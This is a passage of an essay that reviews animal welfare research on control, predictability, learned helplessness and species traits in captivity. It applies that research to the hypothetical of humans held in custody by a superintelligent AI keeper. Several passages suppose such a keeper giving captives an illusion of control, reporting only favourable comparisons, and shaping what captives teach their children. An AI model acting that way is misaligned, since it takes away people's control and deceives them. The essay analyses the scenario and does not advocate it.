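Jay Weiss, a psychologist at Rockefeller University, tested whether control also protects the body. Rats that could turn a wheel to stop shocks to their tails developed less stomach ulceration than yoked partners, which received the same shocks but could not stop them. In *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease* (1972), Weiss concluded that psychological factors were the main cause of the ulcers.

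*Attenuation of gastric lesions by psychological aspect of aggression in rats* (Weiss, Pohorecky and Salman, 1976), a study of 80 rats, found fewer stomach lesions in rats that fought each other during shocks than in rats shocked alone, even though fighting did not stop the shocks. Fighting helped even when a barrier kept the rats from touching. Some of the benefit of pressing a lever may therefore come from doing something, whether or not it works.

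An earlier experiment produced the opposite result. Brady (1958), in *Ulcers in "Executive" Monkeys*, put monkeys in pairs and gave one of each pair a lever that prevented shocks to both. The other had a dummy lever and soon lost interest in it. Only the "executives" developed ulcers, and some died. Badihi (2006), in *The Effects of Complexity, Choice and Control*, a doctoral thesis on marmosets, suggests that the executives suffered from repeatedly losing control, since hours when the lever worked alternated with hours when it didn't.

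The usual explanation is that Brady had not assigned the monkeys at random. He gave the working lever to whichever monkey pressed faster in a preliminary test, and Weiss later found that rats that respond a great deal tend to get more ulcers anyway. Brady's result is therefore poor evidence that control is harmful. Control could still plausibly be a burden when it demands constant attention and mistakes hurt.

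### Noise and stress hormones

Electric shocks are very different from life in a good zoo, and loud noise is a little closer. In *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976) compared four groups of rhesus monkeys: some could control the noise, some could not, some had control and then lost it, and some heard no noise.

The monkeys with control had no more cortisol in their blood than the monkeys that heard nothing. Cortisol was significantly higher in monkeys that never had control and in those that had lost it. Monkeys that had lost control became more aggressive, while those that never had it spent less time in contact with other monkeys.

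People react in a similar way. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, ten healthy volunteers heard 100-decibel noise, about as loud as a motorcycle passing nearby, on two separate days. They could control the noise on only one of the days. After the uncontrollable noise, they reported feeling more helpless, tense, anxious and unhappy, and they had more of a hormone that triggers cortisol release.

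Baratta and colleagues report that in rats, by contrast, stress hormones rise just as much when the animal can stop a shock as when it can't. Both groups also lose some of their taste for sugar water and run less on their wheels. Perhaps control over noise does more for monkeys because a noise they can turn off is hardly stressful, whereas a shock hurts for as long as it lasts. The species may also differ. Either way, control over a bad event seems to protect an animal from some of its effects and not from others.

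### Control over good things

A competent keeper would presumably spare its captives shocks and loud noise, so experiments on pleasant events are more relevant to AI custody, though there are far fewer of them. For *Control and Early Socioemotional Development* (1986), Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four, starting in their second month. Two "master" groups had devices that delivered food, water and treats, and two yoked groups had devices that did nothing. According to the paper, whenever a master monkey worked its device, its own group and the yoked group paired with it both received the reward. The fifth group grew up in a standard laboratory cage without the extra treats.

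The tests began when the monkeys were at least six months old. The master monkeys were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys and explored a playroom more. When the experimenters separated the monkeys from their companions, the masters seemed to cope better, but only when the monkeys had some way to cope actively.

On most measures the yoked monkeys did not differ from those in the standard cage, so apparently their lack of control did not harm them and the treats did not help them much. The masters seem to have benefited from the same treats because they could summon them.

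This is probably the animal experiment closest to the question of a provisioned but powerless life. But it is small, and because monkeys in the same cage affect one another, it effectively compares two groups with two others. Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences*, tested the idea again with 12 infants, some of which could press a lever for treats over 12 weeks. Their ordinary cortisol levels did not differ from those of the yoked infants. But according to Badihi, the masters were more active when alone in a strange place, and their cortisol rose less. The infants that pressed the lever most were also the most active there. That may be because bolder infants pressed more, although this wouldn't explain the difference between the groups.

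*The psychology of control* (Buchanan-Smith and Badihi, 2012) reports an experiment on adult marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. Twelve pairs could control an extra lamp that also warmed the cage, 12 had a lamp they could not control that went on and off at the same times, and 12 had no extra lamp. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of light and warmth, and comparing the first and second shows the effect of control. The lamp improved the marmosets' welfare, and having control over the lamp improved it further, judging by changes in how active the monkeys were and how often they scent-marked, which Badihi's thesis treats as indicators of tension.

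### Knowing what will happen

Control usually brings predictability with it. An animal that decides when the light goes on also knows when it will go on. Badihi doubts that experimenters will ever fully separate the benefits of the two. If most of the benefit comes from predictability, a keeper could provide much of that benefit by announcing its decisions in advance, without giving up any power.

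In a 1976 study, the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of an American retirement home. The 40 residents were split into four groups. One group chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted. Two others received comparable visits, one with notice of the times and one unannounced, and the fourth had no visitors. Residents who chose their visits did about as well as those who only knew about them in advance, and both groups did better than the other two.

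Infants gave a different result. In *Control, warning signals, and distress in infancy*, a study of 66 one-year-olds, some could control a possibly frightening stimulus and others received a signal before it began. Control made boys less afraid and made both sexes more willing to approach. The signal made neither sex more willing to approach, and it made girls more afraid. A warning may do little for someone who can't act on it, or who is too young to be reassured by it. Adults in AI custody would be more like Schulz's residents than the infants, so a keeper that explained its actions well might prevent a fair amount of distress.

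### What helplessness turned out to be

Seligman and Maier called the failure of the yoked dogs "learned helplessness". In their theory, an animal has some control over an outcome if acting in a certain way changes the probability of that outcome. A yoked dog has no control over when its shock ends, because the shock is just as likely to end whether or not the dog presses the panel. They proposed that the dog learns this, expects the same elsewhere and stops trying. Maier and Seligman (1976) set out the evidence and rival explanations at length in *Learned Helplessness*.

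The theory did not readily explain two findings. The effect wore off within two or three days, which is odd for something an animal has learned. Rats that could not stop their shocks also ate less, slept badly and avoided other rats.

Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluded from research on the brain that the theory "got it backwards". Passivity is the default response to a long series of bad events, and what an animal learns is that it has control. In rats it works roughly like this:

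1. Shocks activate a cluster of cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, whether or not the rat can stop them.
2. The serotonin makes the rat passive and fearful.
3. If the rat's own action stops the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection.
4. That part of the cortex then inhibits the brainstem cells, so the rat neither gives up nor becomes unusually fearful.

Baratta and colleagues describe experiments that tested the last two steps. When researchers silenced the prefrontal region, rats still learned to turn a wheel to stop their shocks, but having control no longer protected them. When researchers activated the region in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped shocks as well as rats that had had control.

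A single experience of control can also protect a rat later. Male rats that could stop shocks at 35 days old coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later. Control over shocks also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat happened on a different floor of the building with a different experimenter.

Nearly all this work used males. In female rats, control over shocks gave no protection, although they turned the wheel as well as males did. Females seem to learn the action as a habit, using a brain system that does not detect whether the action has any effect. When researchers inactivated that system, control protected the females too. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in the same way, and Baratta and colleagues urge researchers who study people to check.

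If, as the revised account holds, passivity is the response to prolonged bad events, a captive that suffers none has no obvious reason to become helpless in this sense, even if it controls nothing. Maier and Seligman had originally predicted that food an animal couldn't control would harm it as uncontrollable shocks did, but the yoked infant monkeys were mostly no worse off than those raised in ordinary cages. However, a population that had never learned control might cope badly if its keeper's care failed.

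A less comforting implication is that the protection depends on whether the brain registers control, since the rats with artificially activated brains were protected without having any control. People can also fail to recognize control that they do have. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) describe an earlier experiment by Hiroto in which people who could not stop a loud noise later tended to sit through one they could have escaped. Telling people that their success would depend on chance also made them more passive. A keeper might therefore get much of the benefit by giving captives a convincing illusion of control, as Vonnegut's aliens do with their captives' stock portfolio.

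Giving people real control can also undo the passivity. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, volunteers who had faced uncontrollable events made less effort to avoid a new unpleasant sound, but tried harder again once they had control. This was a short laboratory experiment, so it gives little idea of how people would recover from years of powerlessness.

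### Open doors and free food

Some zoos have tested whether animals benefit from choosing where they spend their time. In a 2005 study at San Diego Zoo, two giant pandas showed fewer signs of agitation when they could move between their exhibit and a bedroom out of public view than when staff kept them in the exhibit. A 2006 study of two polar bears at Lincoln Park Zoo in Chicago found less stereotypic behaviour and more social play when the bears could go into their dens whenever they liked.

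These studies were not yoked, so they cannot separate control from provision. An open door gives a bear a choice, but also shade, quiet and somewhere to hide from visitors, which Hediger would have counted as provision. In a yoked experiment, the zoo would move a second bear in and out whenever the first one moved. The studies also included only two pandas and two polar bears, so they are best read as suggestive.

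Badihi's marmoset study has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Free access to outdoor cages helped marmosets of every age more than any other change she tried, including control over a lamp. But the outdoor cages were also larger and more complex, so some of the benefit may have come from the cages themselves rather than from the freedom to enter and leave. That hardly matters for improving marmosets' lives, but it does matter for working out what a keeper could safely leave out.

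In other choice studies, many animals will work for food even when the same food is in a dish beside them, a behavior psychologists call contrafreeloading. Glen Jensen reported it in rats in 1963, and Badihi lists similar results in other species. She describes rhesus monkeys that worked for food they could have had without effort. She also reports Markowitz's impression, not based on formal observations, that his gibbons and Diana monkeys preferred to work for their food.

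Some animals work for food when they could eat it from a dish, and some researchers take this as a sign that animals want control. Badihi reports Sambrook and Buchanan-Smith's objection that an animal working for food gets less of it than it would by eating from the dish, so its efforts make a reward less likely. The animal may instead be bored, or may be keeping track of other places to find food in case the dish runs out. Some monkeys have touched a switch several thousand times for food rewards, which looks more like a new stereotypy than like independence.

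Not every species chooses to work for food when the same food is free. In a 2021 experiment at the University of California, Davis, 17 pet cats could eat from a tray or a puzzle containing the same food, and they ate more from the tray. Laying hens also work less for their food than the junglefowl they were bred from.

The animals in these experiments could work for food, but they could always fall back on a dish that someone else had filled. Contrafreeloading is therefore decent evidence that a keeper should let its captives do some things for themselves, but weak evidence that they would mind depending on the keeper.

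### Three levels of control

Seligman and Maier's definition applies to one outcome at a time. A marmoset can control its lamp but not when its food arrives or whether it lives in a laboratory. For a life in custody, it helps to separate control over details, over the daily plan and over captivity itself.

| Level of control | What animals have controlled in experiments | What it would mean in AI custody |
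|---|---|---|
| Details | Noise, a lamp, the delivery of treats | Lighting, meals, entertainment |
| The daily plan | Which enclosure to be in, whether to earn food | Where to live, what work to do, whom to see |
| Captivity itself | Nothing | Leaving for good, changing the rules, removing the keeper |

Badihi draws a related distinction between controlling an object in an enclosure, controlling some aspect of the whole enclosure, and moving to a different enclosure. The first two give control only over details. Moving begins to affect the daily plan, but the zoo or laboratory still owns both enclosures.

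The yoked experiments are good evidence that control over details can matter apart from what it provides, at least in some species and for some measures. Studies of open doors bear on control over the daily plan, but they don't separate control from provision. A yoked experiment on the daily plan seems feasible. One group of monkeys could decide when to move, eat and meet their neighbours, while a second group lived through the same day without deciding any of it.

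Giving animals control raises another problem when they live together. A single monkey may take over the device, and Badihi notes that the others in the cage, and perhaps in the room, then have to live with its choices. People could settle such conflicts by voting or taking turns, but somebody would have to enforce the result. In AI custody, the keeper would do so unless it chose not to intervene.

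No experiment tests control over captivity itself, and designing one is hard. An animal that used this control to leave would no longer be captive, and the experimenters would then have to free its yoked partner too. Researchers could compare animals that choose to stay despite an open gate to the wild with animals kept behind a locked one. That might show whether an unused exit matters to an animal that knows about it, but it would not show how much an animal would value a say in the rules, since no animal could understand the offer.

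If control over a lamp does a marmoset good, control over its whole life might do far more. But the benefit could also level off, so that a captive with a hundred small choices would gain little from a larger one. The research on rats slightly favours levelling off. It concerns actions with immediate results, repeated many times in one session, whereas people rarely exercise power over the terms of their own captivity in that way and may never use a right to leave.

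People, however, can think about power that nobody is using, which laboratory marmosets presumably cannot. A woman on the responsive reserve, where residents run their own lives but the keeper can overrule them, could have a thriving farm and still lie awake worrying that the keeper might shut it down. Hiroto's volunteers became more passive because of what an experimenter told them, even though they had not experienced failure, so beliefs about control can affect people directly.

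A superintelligent keeper could therefore give its captives full control over the details of their lives and most of their daily plans, while keeping power over their captivity. The animal evidence supports giving them control over the details and suggests that control over daily plans would help too, but it doesn't show how much the remaining lack of power would hurt. The harm might be close to nothing for people who rarely thought about it and severe for people who thought about little else. Anyone who objects to domination would say that the arrangement wrongs both groups equally.

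The keeper would also still have the power to take its concessions back. The evidence on losing control is mixed. In Hanson and colleagues' experiment, as Badihi describes it, monkeys that lost control over noise had more cortisol than monkeys that had never had control. She also cites hens that made more frustrated calls after losing control over light and food. The retired people in Schulz's study declined steeply after the student visits ended. But Badihi's own marmosets seemed unharmed when they lost their lamps or their outdoor cages, and a study of rats also found no effect. Badihi, Morris and Buchanan-Smith (2007), in *The effects of increased space, complexity and choice, together with their loss*, followed one marmoset family and warned that losing a larger, more complex enclosure might do harm.

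All these studies measured what happened after the loss of control. None tested animals that still had control and knew they might lose it, which is the situation people on the responsive reserve would live in.

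## Which species cope with captivity, and where humans would fall

Most of the experiments on control used rats, dogs or monkeys, and even male and female rats differed in whether control protected them. Anyone who applies these results to people is guessing which animals people most resemble. Some species adjust easily to captivity, while others do badly in similar conditions. If researchers can find the traits that separate these species, they can make the guess a little less arbitrary by checking which of those traits humans have.

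### How the comparative method works

Researchers look for these traits with the comparative method, a statistical comparison of many species that corrects for shared ancestry. For each species, they average some measure of trouble in captivity, such as time spent pacing, and some trait in the wild, such as the area an animal roams. Then they test whether the two are correlated.

Four invented species show why they have to correct for ancestry:

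| Invented species | Home range in the wild (km²) | Time spent pacing in zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 10 | 5% |
| Cat B | 20 | 4% |
| Bear A | 100 | 20% |
| Bear B | 200 | 19% |

These four species amount to little more than one comparison between two families, cats and bears. Ranging and pacing have a correlation of 0.86 across the four, but it comes entirely from bears pacing more than cats. Within each family, the species that ranges further paces slightly less. Bears are also heavier and eat more plants, and since they inherited all these traits together, any of them could be the cause, so the correlation is weak evidence that roaming makes a species hard to keep.

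If cat B had instead paced for 8% of the time and bear B for 25%, pacing would have risen with range within each family as well as between them, and a trait found only in bears could not explain that. Real analyses include a whole family tree in the calculation, so that two close relatives count for less than two distant ones.

The usual result is an R², the share of the variation between species that a trait accounts for. It doesn't describe differences within a species, and it can't prove that the trait causes the variation.

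### Carnivores that keep moving

The best-known study of this kind is Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason's *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, published in *Nature* in 2003. They compared 33 carnivore species on pacing, infant deaths and several aspects of life in the wild to learn why some species, such as snow leopards, seem to thrive in captivity while others, such as polar bears, do not.

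Wide-ranging carnivores paced more and lost more of their young. Polar bears, whose average range is about the size of Portugal, did worst. According to CBS News, they lost 65% of their infants and spent 25% of their time pacing, in enclosures about a millionth the size of that range. Science News' *Carnivores in Captivity* reported that infant deaths in captivity did not track infant deaths in the wild, so the struggling species were not simply those with fragile young. How a species hunted made no difference, although many people had assumed pacing was frustrated hunting. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

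Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypic route tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range*, retested this with another decade of observations and stricter rules about sample size. Home range still predicted pacing, but it no longer predicted infant deaths. The researchers could not tell whether the original link to infant deaths was a fluke or the new analysis had missed a real effect.

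Range size also left most of the variation in pacing unexplained, and it is correlated with other traits. Wide-ranging carnivores tend to be large, need more energy and live at low densities. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) tested twelve such traits in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* to find out which one mattered, using data on 456 pacing animals of 27 species and 13,518 zoo births in 42 species.

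The trait that mattered was itinerant living, meaning that an animal uses one part of its range for a while and then moves on. They measured it in three steps:

1. Treat the species' yearly home range as a circle and work out the distance around it.
2. Find how far the animal typically travels in a day.
3. Divide the daily distance by the distance around the circle.

A low ratio means that the animal covers only a small part of its range each day. A giant panda's range is about 7.6 square kilometres, and a circle of that area is nearly 10 kilometres around. The panda's ratio of 0.04 therefore implies that it moves roughly 400 metres a day. The ratio is 0.08 for the wolf, 0.36 for the American mink and 1.17 for the red fox. The mink and the red fox are the carnivores that fur farmers most often keep.

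Range size alone explained 18% of the variation between species in pacing. The ratio explained 63%, or 44% without the polar bear, which had an unusually strong influence on the result. When Bandeli and colleagues left out the polar bear, range size explained nothing beyond what the ratio did. The ratio also predicted deaths before the age of one, though much more weakly. Some of those death rates are high even compared with those in the wild. Grey seals lose 63% of their pups in zoos and about 40% to 60% in the wild, where they also face predators and hunger. Tidière and colleagues' longevity figures exclude these deaths because they start at an animal's first birthday.

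The main pacing result calls for caution because it rests on 19 species and crudely treats every range as a circle. Its averages also include only animals that pace, so they show how severe the habit is, not how common. But the result held when each species was removed in turn, and it changes the advice to zoos. Only huge enclosures would help if polar bears suffered from a lack of space, but if they suffer because they can't decide to move on, zoos might do more good with several linked enclosures, regular novelty and problems to solve. Bandeli and colleagues suggest all three and say nobody has yet worked out which works best.

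### Parrots with large brains

Polar bears and wolves don't tell us whether intelligence makes captivity harder. People often assume that it does, which is one reason why great apes get more legal protection than rats. The comparative study of pet parrots by Mellor and colleagues was the first to find evidence for it. (Emma Mellor led this study. David Mellor, who devised the Five Domains model, is a different researcher.)

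They surveyed owners online for 15 months and, after quality checks, had data on 1,378 birds of 50 species. Owners reported three kinds of abnormal behaviour. Whole-body movements, such as pacing a fixed route, affected 23.2% of the birds, and feather damage affected 20.8%. The third kind was other repetitive use of the beak or tongue, such as biting the cage bars. The researchers measured breeding by how many chicks each pair hatched in a year, using 1991 census data on 10,255 pairs of 115 species in American collections.

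The study measured intelligence as brain volume adjusted for body size. Species with relatively larger brains showed more stereotypic behaviour, and brain volume explained 19% of the variation between species in the whole-body kind and 26% in the oral kind. It did not predict feather damage, which was more common in species whose natural diet needs a lot of handling, such as hard nuts and tree seeds. The need for handling explained 16% of the variation in feather damage. A parrot fed pellets may redirect its unused food-handling movements to its own feathers, or it may lack some nutrient or fibre.

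Parrot species that feed in large flocks were not at greater risk. This is surprising, because many pet parrots live without other parrots. But flock size may be a poor measure of how much a species needs company. Mellor and colleagues used it because they had no data on the number or strength of birds' bonds, and a parrot could feed in a flock of hundreds but depend mainly on its mate.

Brain size also did not predict hatching rates, which is the main reason to doubt that large-brained parrots are worse off overall. Small-brained species might be just as stressed but show it by becoming inactive, which owners would easily miss. Mellor and colleagues think it more likely that hatching is too crude a measure, since inbreeding, artificial incubation and a shortage of compatible mates all affect it. The hatching data also came from different birds, about thirty years earlier.

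They tested nine traits against four outcomes, plus one extra test, so a couple of apparent effects could easily have arisen by chance. The two brain results are probably too strong to be due to chance, and neither depended on any one species. A bigger problem is that the number of new feeding tricks birdwatchers had reported for each species predicted none of the outcomes. If intelligence were the problem, inventive species should also have done badly, though the reports may be too patchy to show it.

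### Whether flexibility protects

An opposing hypothesis is that clever species should do better in captivity because they can adapt. *Plastic animals in cages*, a 2013 paper by Georgia Mason and five colleagues, compares captivity with urbanisation and other rapid changes that people impose on wild animals. It argues that animals in cages and in growing cities face some of the same problems, including closer contact with people, limits on natural behaviour and a changed climate. Large-brained, inventive birds and species with broad diets tend to cope well with such changes in the wild. Captive-born animals can adapt too, and sometimes have smaller stress responses than parents caught as adults.

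Parrots gave this hypothesis little support. Species with broader diets or more kinds of habitat did no better in captivity than specialists, and species with large brains showed more abnormal behaviour. Yet the monk parakeet, one of the species most prone to abnormal behaviour as a pet, has settled very successfully in new countries. Mason and her colleagues note that captivity tends to be safer but more monotonous than a changing wild environment. It seems plausible that a large brain, though useful for solving new problems, is a burden to an animal that has none to solve.

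Orangutans show how hard it is to decide between the two hypotheses. According to *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (2025), life in a zoo increases how much they investigate and manipulate things. They might be flexible apes making good use of their free time, or they might be bored, since mink from bare cages were quicker to investigate almost anything.

Evidence from other groups is thin. Kroshko and colleagues tested brain volume in carnivores and found no effect. *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing* (Mellor and Mason, 2023) lists brain volume as untested in primates and hoofed animals. *An update on captive cetacean welfare* reports that captive orcas bite and chew the hard surfaces of their tanks, but it also describes a large study of dolphins that found no repetitive swimming routes and a wide range of normal behaviour. The review doesn't compare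 species by brain size, so it can't show whether brain size matters in whales and dolphins.

### Monkeys, apes and hoofed animals

Primates are the most relevant animals for placing humans. Pomerantz, Meiri and Terkel compared 24 species of zoo primate in 2013. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Reasons For Stereotypical Behavior In Zoo-Housed Primates*, hair-pulling occurred in 75% of the species and pacing in 50%. Hair-pulling was more common in species that naturally live in large groups. Pacing increased with the distance a species travels in a day, but not with the size of its range.

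These results agree only partly with those from other animals. In carnivores, daily travel seemed to matter, but the effect disappeared when Kroshko and colleagues controlled for range size. Large groups predicted hair-pulling in primates but not feather damage, the nearest equivalent, in parrots.

Mellor and Mason describe an analysis of 38 hoofed species by Lewis, Parker and colleagues, who found no sign that ranging mattered. Species that eat leaves and twigs showed more stereotypic behaviour than species that eat grass, and they also seem to live less of their potential lifespan in zoos. Female giraffes, which eat leaves, live on average to 36% of their species' maximum age, compared with 59% for the Arabian oryx, which eats grass.

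No single trait makes a species hard to keep. What an animal can't easily do without seems to depend on how its ancestors spent their time, and results from one taxonomic order don't reliably apply to another.

### Where humans would fall

Humans can still be placed on each of these traits:

| Trait | Results in animals | Where humans fall | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itinerant living | More pacing in carnivores | High for foragers, low for settled people | Towards distress, weakly |
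| Long daily travel | More pacing in primates | High for foragers, who walk further than other apes | Towards distress, weakly |
| Large relative brain | More stereotypic behaviour in parrots, no effect in carnivores | Far above any captive species | Towards distress, weakly |
| Food that needs handling | More feather damage in parrots | High, since people peel, grind and cook | Towards distress, very weakly |
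| Large groups | More hair-pulling in primates, no added risk in parrots | High | Towards distress if the keeper isolates people |
| Broad diet and habitat | No effect in parrots | Extremely high | Towards coping in theory, with no support from the parrots |

Most rows of the table suggest that captivity would distress humans, but some are more worrying than others. A keeper could let people cook and live together in groups, and daily travel needs little more than somewhere to walk. Itinerant living and large brains are harder to provide for.

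People have lived at both ends of the itinerant scale. On rough but plausible figures, a band of foragers that uses 500 square kilometres in a year and walks 10 kilometres a day would have a ratio of about 0.13, closer to the wolf's than to the mink's. A farmer who walks 5 kilometres a day within 20 square kilometres would have a ratio of about 0.32, close to the mink's. Our ancestors were foragers for far longer than they have been farmers, so we may well have inherited an urge to move on. But billions of people now live settled lives without pacing as captive polar bears do. Either the urge is weak, or people satisfy it with holidays, new jobs and house moves, which a keeper could allow or forbid.

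The brain-size trend across fifty parrot species should not be extended to humans, even though our extreme brain size makes this row look the most alarming. *Evolution of primate vocal repertoires* (2026) gives an average braincase volume of about 404 millilitres for the great apes in its sample. The human average is around 1,350, in a body much lighter than a gorilla's. But parrots and primates last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and a straight line extended far enough will eventually predict impossible values, such as more than 24 hours of pacing a day.

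How well a species copes also depends on how it is kept. The parrots lived in people's homes, often in ordinary cages, and the carnivores in zoos, so the comparisons show which species suffer most in roughly the conditions keepers provide now. If large-brained parrots do badly because they have no problems to solve, an enclosure full of puzzles might suit them better than it would suit a simpler bird. The same may be true of people. The animal comparisons therefore suggest that humans would be among the harder species to keep well in a dull place, but they are much weaker evidence of how humans would fare in an interesting one.

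### The human zoo

Zoo researchers usually compare captive animals with wild ones. Humans have no equivalent wild population, because most people already live in conditions very different from those in which the species evolved.

Desmond Morris, a zoologist and former curator of mammals at London Zoo, compared city dwellers to captive animals in *The Human Zoo* (1969). He objected to calling the city a concrete jungle because he thought animals in real jungles behave much better than city people. Captive animals mutilate themselves, attack their young and overeat, and he saw the same behaviour in cities. He thought people evolved for small tribes and now live among strangers in enormous groups. But he also thought people put up with the city because it offers excitement and a constant supply of new ideas, and that people whose survival is secure go looking for stimulation.

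His contrast was partly wrong. Field researchers later found that male lions and langur monkeys often kill infants in the wild. He also could not separate the effects of city life from those of poverty. But the baseline problem remains, and it affects both sides of the argument about AI custody.

Many city dwellers are happy, though they buy their food, work indoors and live among strangers. Someone who thinks good care is enough can cite them as evidence that a mismatch with the conditions humans evolved in doesn't always cause chronic distress. Someone who thinks captivity does harm can reply that much of today's depression and loneliness may come from this mismatch, and that custody would add to it.

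Neither argument is strong, because cities and enclosures differ in the respects that seem to matter most. A bored office worker can move to the coast, start a band or run for the council, even if she never does. Most cities are also less monotonous than most cages. Happy city dwellers are good evidence that people can do without hunting and gathering, but poor evidence that they can do without choosing how to live.

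The baseline also affects how anyone would judge the result. Captive humans might be less depressed than people in a poor city today but more depressed than people in a rich, free and peaceful country. A keeper could truthfully report only the first comparison.

### What no animal sample covers

The comparative studies include wolves, macaws and macaques, but no animal that can discuss its situation. Some differences between humans and the captive animals scientists have studied would probably make captivity easier to bear, and others would make it harder.

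Language would probably reduce people's distress in captivity. They could tell the keeper what they wanted and understand its explanations, whereas a sick zoo animal can't be told that an injection will help. They could also settle quarrels and comfort one another. But a rumour that the keeper had destroyed the next settlement could frighten people who had seen nothing. Complaints would help only if the keeper acted on them, and having requests refused could cause distress that animals unable to make requests don't face.

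Culture would probably lower distress as well. People create their own novelty, whereas zoo carnivores depend on keepers for it. Even a few thousand isolated people could produce songs, feuds, sports, religions and recipes, which their grandchildren would inherit and change. This is perhaps the best reason to think that humans would be less troubled by boredom, which may be what distresses large-brained parrots. But culture can also make people mind captivity more, by teaching them to despise dependence or to honour ancestors who fought. A keeper that wanted quiet captives might try to shape what they taught their children, which would weaken one of their main ways of coping.

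Memory of freedom would probably raise distress, at least in the first generation. Psychologists use the term "negative contrast" for the extra frustration of an animal that has known something better. Kroshko and colleagues planned to test this in carnivores. If animals pace because they miss ranging, the link between range and pacing should be strongest in animals caught as adults. If captivity instead damages a developing brain, the link should be strongest in animals born in zoos. They asked zoos and other researchers where the animals were born, but could establish this for only about 15% of them, so they dropped the test.

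The other evidence is limited and mixed. Among ten chimpanzees at the sanctuary in Spain, Chen and colleagues found somewhat more abnormal behaviour in the wild-born animals than in the captive-born ones, but the difference was not significant. Among Asian elephants in European zoos, those born in the zoos died younger than those born in the wild. Greater distress in wild-caught animals would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from capture, transport and the loss of their families as well as from memories of life in the wild.

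In humans, the memory of freedom would outlast the people who had been free. A child born in custody could read novels about people who emigrated or overthrew their rulers, and miss a life she had never had, which a captive-born wolf cannot do. Captive-born animals may get relief from knowing nothing else, but that relief would come more slowly to people unless the keeper removed the books.

Knowing that they were captives would probably also make people more distressed, though it is hard to say by how much. As far as anyone can tell, a polar bear knows that it can't get past the wall but not that somebody decided to put the wall there. A person would know that, and might feel humiliated or wonder what the keeper wanted. Prisoners know that they are captives, but so much else about prison is distressing that their misery doesn't show how much the knowledge itself contributes.

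Religious belief, which Luck used to test the argument about freedom, may be a closer comparison. Many people find it comforting that a God they trust controls what happens to them, which suggests that knowing they are in someone's power hurts people mainly when they distrust whoever has it. Humans kept by an AI might have good reason to distrust it, and even a kind AI would have trouble proving its intentions to people who could not check them.

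## What the keeper wants the animals for, and how it changes them

People kept by an AI could predict much of their treatment if they knew what it wanted them for, though they might never be able to check its intentions. Human keepers mostly give animals what the keepers' purpose requires. Egg farmers feed caged hens well because hungry hens lay fewer eggs, but few gave them a perch until European law required one.

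### What different keepers provide

| Keeper | What it needs from the animal | What it therefore provides | What it has little reason to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | To be visible, survive and breed | Food, vets, selected mates, an enclosure that pleases visitors | Privacy, free choice of mates |
| Laboratory | Comparable results | Constant diet, light and temperature, protection from infection | Variety, a long life |
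| Farm | Meat, eggs, milk or fur at low cost | Enough feed, shelter and medicine for growth and breeding | Space, things to do, a long life |
| Home | Company | Affection, often good medical care | Company of its own kind, control over when it goes out |

Law and public pressure fill some of the gaps in the last column, mostly where outsiders can see the animals and like them. Zoos face the most pressure because their visitors see the enclosures and pay for them. In May 2025 the British government published new zoo standards, which call for larger elephant enclosures and an end to pools where visitors handle fish. Zoos have until 2027 to comply.

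Laboratories work mostly out of sight. The American law that protects the well-being of laboratory primates does not cover the rats and mice bred for research, which are the great majority of laboratory mammals. Those are the animals that sickened and died sooner in conventional cages. British law obliges pet owners to meet their animals' needs, but nobody inspects an ordinary home unless someone complains. Farmers face the hardest conflict, because almost anything they add for the animal's sake raises the price of what they sell.

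### Foxes that would not breed and mink that would

A keeper sometimes has to meet an animal's needs to get what it wants from the animal. In nineteenth-century Canada, fur traders tried repeatedly to farm foxes, but most captive foxes would not mate and the females often ate their young. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) describes how Charles Dalton succeeded on Prince Edward Island after Robert Oulton persuaded him to make the pens more natural. They used large enclosures with hollow logs for dens and had a breeding pair by 1883.

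American mink breed readily in a wire cage about 90 centimetres long, so mink farmers had no such reason to change anything. The industry cited the good health and large litters of its mink as proof that they had adapted. Scientists had already objected that many farm animals breed well despite severe welfare problems, as *The welfare of farmed mink (Mustela vison) in relation to housing* points out.

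Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested the industry's claim with the weighted doors described earlier. The details here come from their manuscript of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*. Eight male and eight female mink each had a standard farm cage joined to seven compartments. One compartment led to a pool 20 centimetres deep. Five others held either a high platform, a second nest, toys, a plastic tunnel, or new objects every day (including traffic cones). The last was empty, to show whether the mink only wanted more room. The weight on the doors started at zero, went no higher than 1.25 kilograms, and stayed the same for a week at a time.

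The researchers used four measures of how much the mink valued each compartment, including the heaviest door they would push and how steeply their visits fell as the doors got heavier. The pool ranked first on all four. They then shut 14 of the mink out of one thing at a time for 24 hours. Cortisol in the minks' urine rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but did not rise without the second nest or the empty compartment.

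The manuscript treats the two cortisol increases as statistically indistinguishable. But the test result it gives for the difference (t = 2.47) would normally count as significant with 14 animals, so either the figure is an error or losing the pool was somewhat less stressful than losing food. Cortisol rose most in the mink that became most active, so some of the increase may reflect exertion. These mink had also used the pool for weeks before losing it, whereas farmed mink have never swum. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017) note in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* that experiments where mink work for swimming water consistently show that they value it highly, while other kinds of study suggest the opposite.

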